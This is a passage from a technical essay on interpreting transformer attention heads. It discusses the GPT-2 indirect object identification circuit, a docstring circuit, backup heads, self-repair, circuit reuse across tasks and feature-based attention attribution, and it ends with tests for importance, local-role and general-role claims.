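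It is less certain how often language models need such wide heads. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers learning a linear relationship from examples in the prompt also fail unless each head has nearly as many dimensions as the input. But both tasks use vectors that can point in any direction, while text may require a head to recognise only a limited set of features. Adler's calculation shows that a fairly small head can match many items from a known set. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) also finds diminishing returns from wider heads, especially on long sequences.

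A high-rank unit can still be simple. In Amsel and colleagues' one-layer models, the full-width heads learned a $W_{QK}$ very close to a negative multiple of the identity matrix. This matrix has full rank, yet "attend to the least similar vector" describes it almost completely. Methods that search for low-rank parts would break this head into 64 pieces and would not reveal the simple rule. Luger and colleagues would like someone to find a comparable description of a high-rank head in a language model and show that it holds across ordinary text.

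## What do circuit claims made head by head still establish?

A researcher who labels each head in a circuit with a role may be making any of three claims. An importance claim is that these heads affect the model's answers on these prompts. A local-role claim is that each head also does a particular job on those prompts, such as copying a name. A general-role claim is that the head does the same job wherever it is active.

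Polysemantic heads are mainly a problem for claims about a head's general role. When a behaviour is distributed across several heads, the main concern is that a list of important heads may be incomplete.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of examples, by 3.56 logits on average. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

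| Class | What the heads do on these prompts |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry that signal to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
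| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. When they removed every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. They left the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without them.

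A high score doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 logits instead of 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, then compared the average logit differences $F$:

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

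Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one. Removing that copy ruins the circuit's performance but not the model's, so the gap between them is large. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but searching for the sets with the largest gaps revealed some of up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect. The evidence that the listed heads matter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the list and its connections are complete.

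### One head, two roles in the same prompt

The docstring circuit was found in the four-layer model whose head 1.4 switches between attention patterns. In each prompt, a Python function defines arguments such as "load, size, files, last", and its documentation then describes them in order. Once the documentation has described "load" and "size", the model should predict "files". The researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that the model couldn't succeed just by counting lines.

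In the definition, head 1.4 moves the identity of "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 moves that information on to "files". In the documentation, head 1.4 acts as an induction head and moves the identity of "size" to the position where the model makes its prediction. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match between these two copies to attend to "files" and predict it.

Head 1.4 therefore has two roles at different positions in one prompt. In short test prompts, it did induction from a newline, attended to recent tokens from a comma, and was inactive at most ordinary words. But an equals sign just before the comma could switch it to induction. Local-role claims can account for this if they specify a position as well as a head, as Wang and colleagues do.

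The researchers kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from altered prompts. The model then chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Restoring three more heads raised this to 58%. But removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads lower accuracy. A circuit can therefore match the full model's score partly because it leaves out both helpful and harmful heads, whose effects offset each other.

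Patching can also miss essential heads because it detects only information that differs between the two prompts. It missed two of the eight heads for this reason. One of them supplies information about position, which was the same in both prompts.

### If a head has another job

Suppose a head helps with task A on 1% of tokens and with an unrelated task B on another 10%. Tests on prompts for task A will still correctly show that the head matters for that task and what it does there, because task B never arises on those prompts.

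However, "A head" is a misleading name, because ten-elevenths of the tokens on which the head is useful belong to task B. If removing the head raises the loss by 0.5 on each of those tokens, the average loss over all text rises by 0.005 because of A and by 0.05 because of B. Someone who removed the head to suppress A would do ten times as much damage to B, and tests on A's prompts would not reveal the damage to B.

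This is a realistic risk because many of GPT-2 Small's heads appear to have several roles, and the first label for Haiku's answer-selection head proved too narrow. A label can also be too narrow for a head with only one main role, as "negative name mover" was for head 10.7.

### If a job has several heads

Suppose four heads each add 0.5 logits to the right answer, for a total of 2. A search that removes one head at a time and keeps those whose removal lowers the logit by more than 1 will find none of them. Removing all four together would reveal the whole effect, but GPT-2 Small has about 17 million possible groups of four heads. A lower threshold would find these four, along with many other heads with small effects.

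The example assumes that the heads' effects simply add up. If any one of the four heads were enough, removing one would change nothing. If all four were necessary, removing any one would eliminate the full 2-logit effect, and the four separate effects would misleadingly add up to 8 logits.

Patching in both directions helps to distinguish cases where either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour from cases where both are necessary. If either is enough, damaging one head in a normal run has no effect, but restoring one in a damaged run brings the behaviour back. If both are necessary, damaging one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

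A model may also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) scaled the output of each head in Llama 3 models by a learned number between 0 and 1, then classified heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a task. They found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role depended on its interactions with other heads. Showing that one set is sufficient therefore does not show that the model normally relies on that set alone.

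### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They identified eight backup heads that made up for the loss. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name or the subject of a clause. The term "backup name mover" therefore describes these heads better in a damaged model than in an intact one.

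McDougall and colleagues explain part of this compensation, known as self-repair. The negative heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it, so removing the name movers leaves less to suppress. For example, if the name movers add 3 logits and the negative heads subtract 1, removing the name movers lowers the total by only 2. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, and attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

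Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, caused this self-repair. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models trained without dropout also show self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that after a whole attention layer was removed, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning how much its output directly raises the right token's logit, with how much that logit changed when they replaced the output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the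 head.

Some self-repair doesn't involve any other head. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which amplifies everything that remains. If the right token's logit was $\ell$, the head's direct effect was $e$, and the new scale is $S'$, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,e$$

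If $\ell$ is 10, $e$ is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head has little effect in the intact model.

### What features added to the name circuit

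Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its earlier position. Position mattered more, but the researchers did not work out how the model represents it.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* identifies three learned features in layer 5, which contains some of the circuit's induction heads. Removing these features noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three were active on repeated names and seemed to depend on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the model records which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its place in the sentence.

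The researchers tested this without the autoencoder. In the original run, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from altered prompts. On their scale, zeroing those outputs scores 0% and leaving them intact scores 100%. Using prompts with different names and extra text in two places, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", kept 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" kept 43%. The original account was right about where the signal came from, but the head labels did not show what the signal meant.

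Heads with the same label can also behave differently. The two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, look redundant, but 5.1 specialises in longer matches. When only one earlier token matched in a random sequence, 5.5 gave the expected token about 0.7 of its attention and 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. With longer matches, 5.1 also gave it more than 0.7. On ordinary text, shortening a match to one token reduced the attention from 5.1 from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still gave 0.43.

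A single head's role can also be subdivided. *Beyond Components* assigns different functions to different directions in name mover head 9.6, including one that tracks which entity is prominent and one that responds to the start of a sequence.

### The same heads in another task

If a head does the same thing in a different task, the case that it has a general role becomes stronger. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They then studied prompts that list three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one.

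The two circuits contained 32 heads between them and shared 25, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. In both tasks, many of the same heads detected a repeated word and copied the answer. But the colour task used three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last token, in place of three inhibition heads and a negative name mover. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had almost no effect.

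The inhibition heads were still active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs slightly improved the logit difference. A head can therefore keep the same mechanism in a new task without being useful there, so its role and its importance need separate tests.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these three heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. However, the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, and the negative head could have helped simply by lowering those colours' logits. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

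Not all circuits overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that a GPT-2 circuit for predicting larger numbers shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the original name circuit. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the name circuit as breaking under small changes in syntax, although its components are often highly modular. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Nainani and colleagues, who found that the circuit was reused on varied prompts, but with extra input connections. Both descriptions could be right if the heads keep their roles while the connections between them change.

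### From head labels to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention on a given prompt through features, with heads as the routes between them. Suppose a feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $d_s$ at one position influences another, with strength $a_t$ and direction $d_t$, at a later position. The part of this influence that passes through head $h$ is

$$a_s a_t\,\bigl(d_t^T W_{OV}^h d_s\bigr)\,A^h_{ts}$$

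Summing this over the layer's heads gives the total influence through attention. If four heads each contribute 0.5, the total is 2, so the connection is visible even though no head contributes more than 1. For each head, the method then lists the pairs of query and key features that raised or lowered its attention score. A polysemantic head is less of a problem here, because the features for its other functions are usually absent from the prompt.

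Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with the word for "big". The heads involved in changing "small" to "big" attend to "small" partly because of features for opposites at the query position. Weakening those features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead. In another prompt, the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", which followed "Aunt Mary" earlier in the text. Two separate matches contribute to the attention. A feature for "Mary" matches one for "the token after Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matches another such feature. The label "induction head" would describe only the first match.

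The method still leaves out much of the computation. It explains attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. Suppose a constant term adds 5 to the score of all three options in a multiple-choice question, and a "correct answer" feature adds another 3 to the right one. The constant is the largest term on the right option's list, but it has no effect on the choice among the options. With or without it, the right option gets

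$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+2}\approx 0.91$$

of the attention paid to the three. A researcher can compare the lists by hand, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify the important competition. Their lists also omit positional information that enters through rotary encoding rather than the residual stream.

Other gaps come from the features. The autoencoders don't reconstruct the residual stream perfectly, and the resulting error terms hid how the model computes its "correct answer" features. The method also needs residual-stream features at every layer, because 12 heads per layer and the option to bypass each layer would otherwise give $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes through five layers. Using these features makes the influences through MLPs nonlinear, so the explanation may hold only near the prompt under study.

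### What a head-level claim needs

A head-level account can still be accurate for a stated task and distribution. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a part for task A and a part for task B. If the part for task B is zero on every prompt in the study, describing only the part for task A omits nothing about the head's output on those prompts. Wang and colleagues limited their main claims to sentences from 15 templates and compared their approach to studying model organisms in biology, where a narrow case can yield findings that matter more widely.

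Their account also led to the useful prediction that mentioning the right name twice should cause errors, because the model uses repetition to rule out a name. When the right name was repeated, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the wrong name was mentioned an extra time. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have guessed these examples without knowing the circuit. The inhibition heads also attended to the second mention of the right name, which the original account did not cover. The successful intervention in the colour task was a harder test because it required predicting how other heads would respond on a different task.

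Kadem and Zheng describe two common requirements for a faithful explanation: removing the parts it calls important should do substantial damage, and removing the rest should do little. But these tests assume that one part's effect doesn't depend on which others are present, which redundancy and self-repair often violate. The three kinds of claim therefore need different checks:

| Claim | Checks |
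|---|---|
| These heads matter on these prompts | State the prompts, positions and replacement outputs. Remove heads in groups as well as singly, patch in both directions, and search for sets that make the circuit and the full model disagree. |
| Each head has this role there | Change one property of the prompt at a time. Test where the head attends and what it writes, and measure its direct effect with later components frozen. |
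| Each head has this role in general | Examine ordinary text, including weak activity. Measure how much of the head's total effect the role explains, and check what else breaks without the head. |

The study of head 10.7 is a good model for claiming that a head has a general role. McDougall and colleagues sampled cases from the 5% of predictions on ordinary text that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted their definition of copy suppression. They then checked the weights across the whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. For 95.7%, a query predicting the token matched that token's key better than any other key. Even with these results and their ablations, they could not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.
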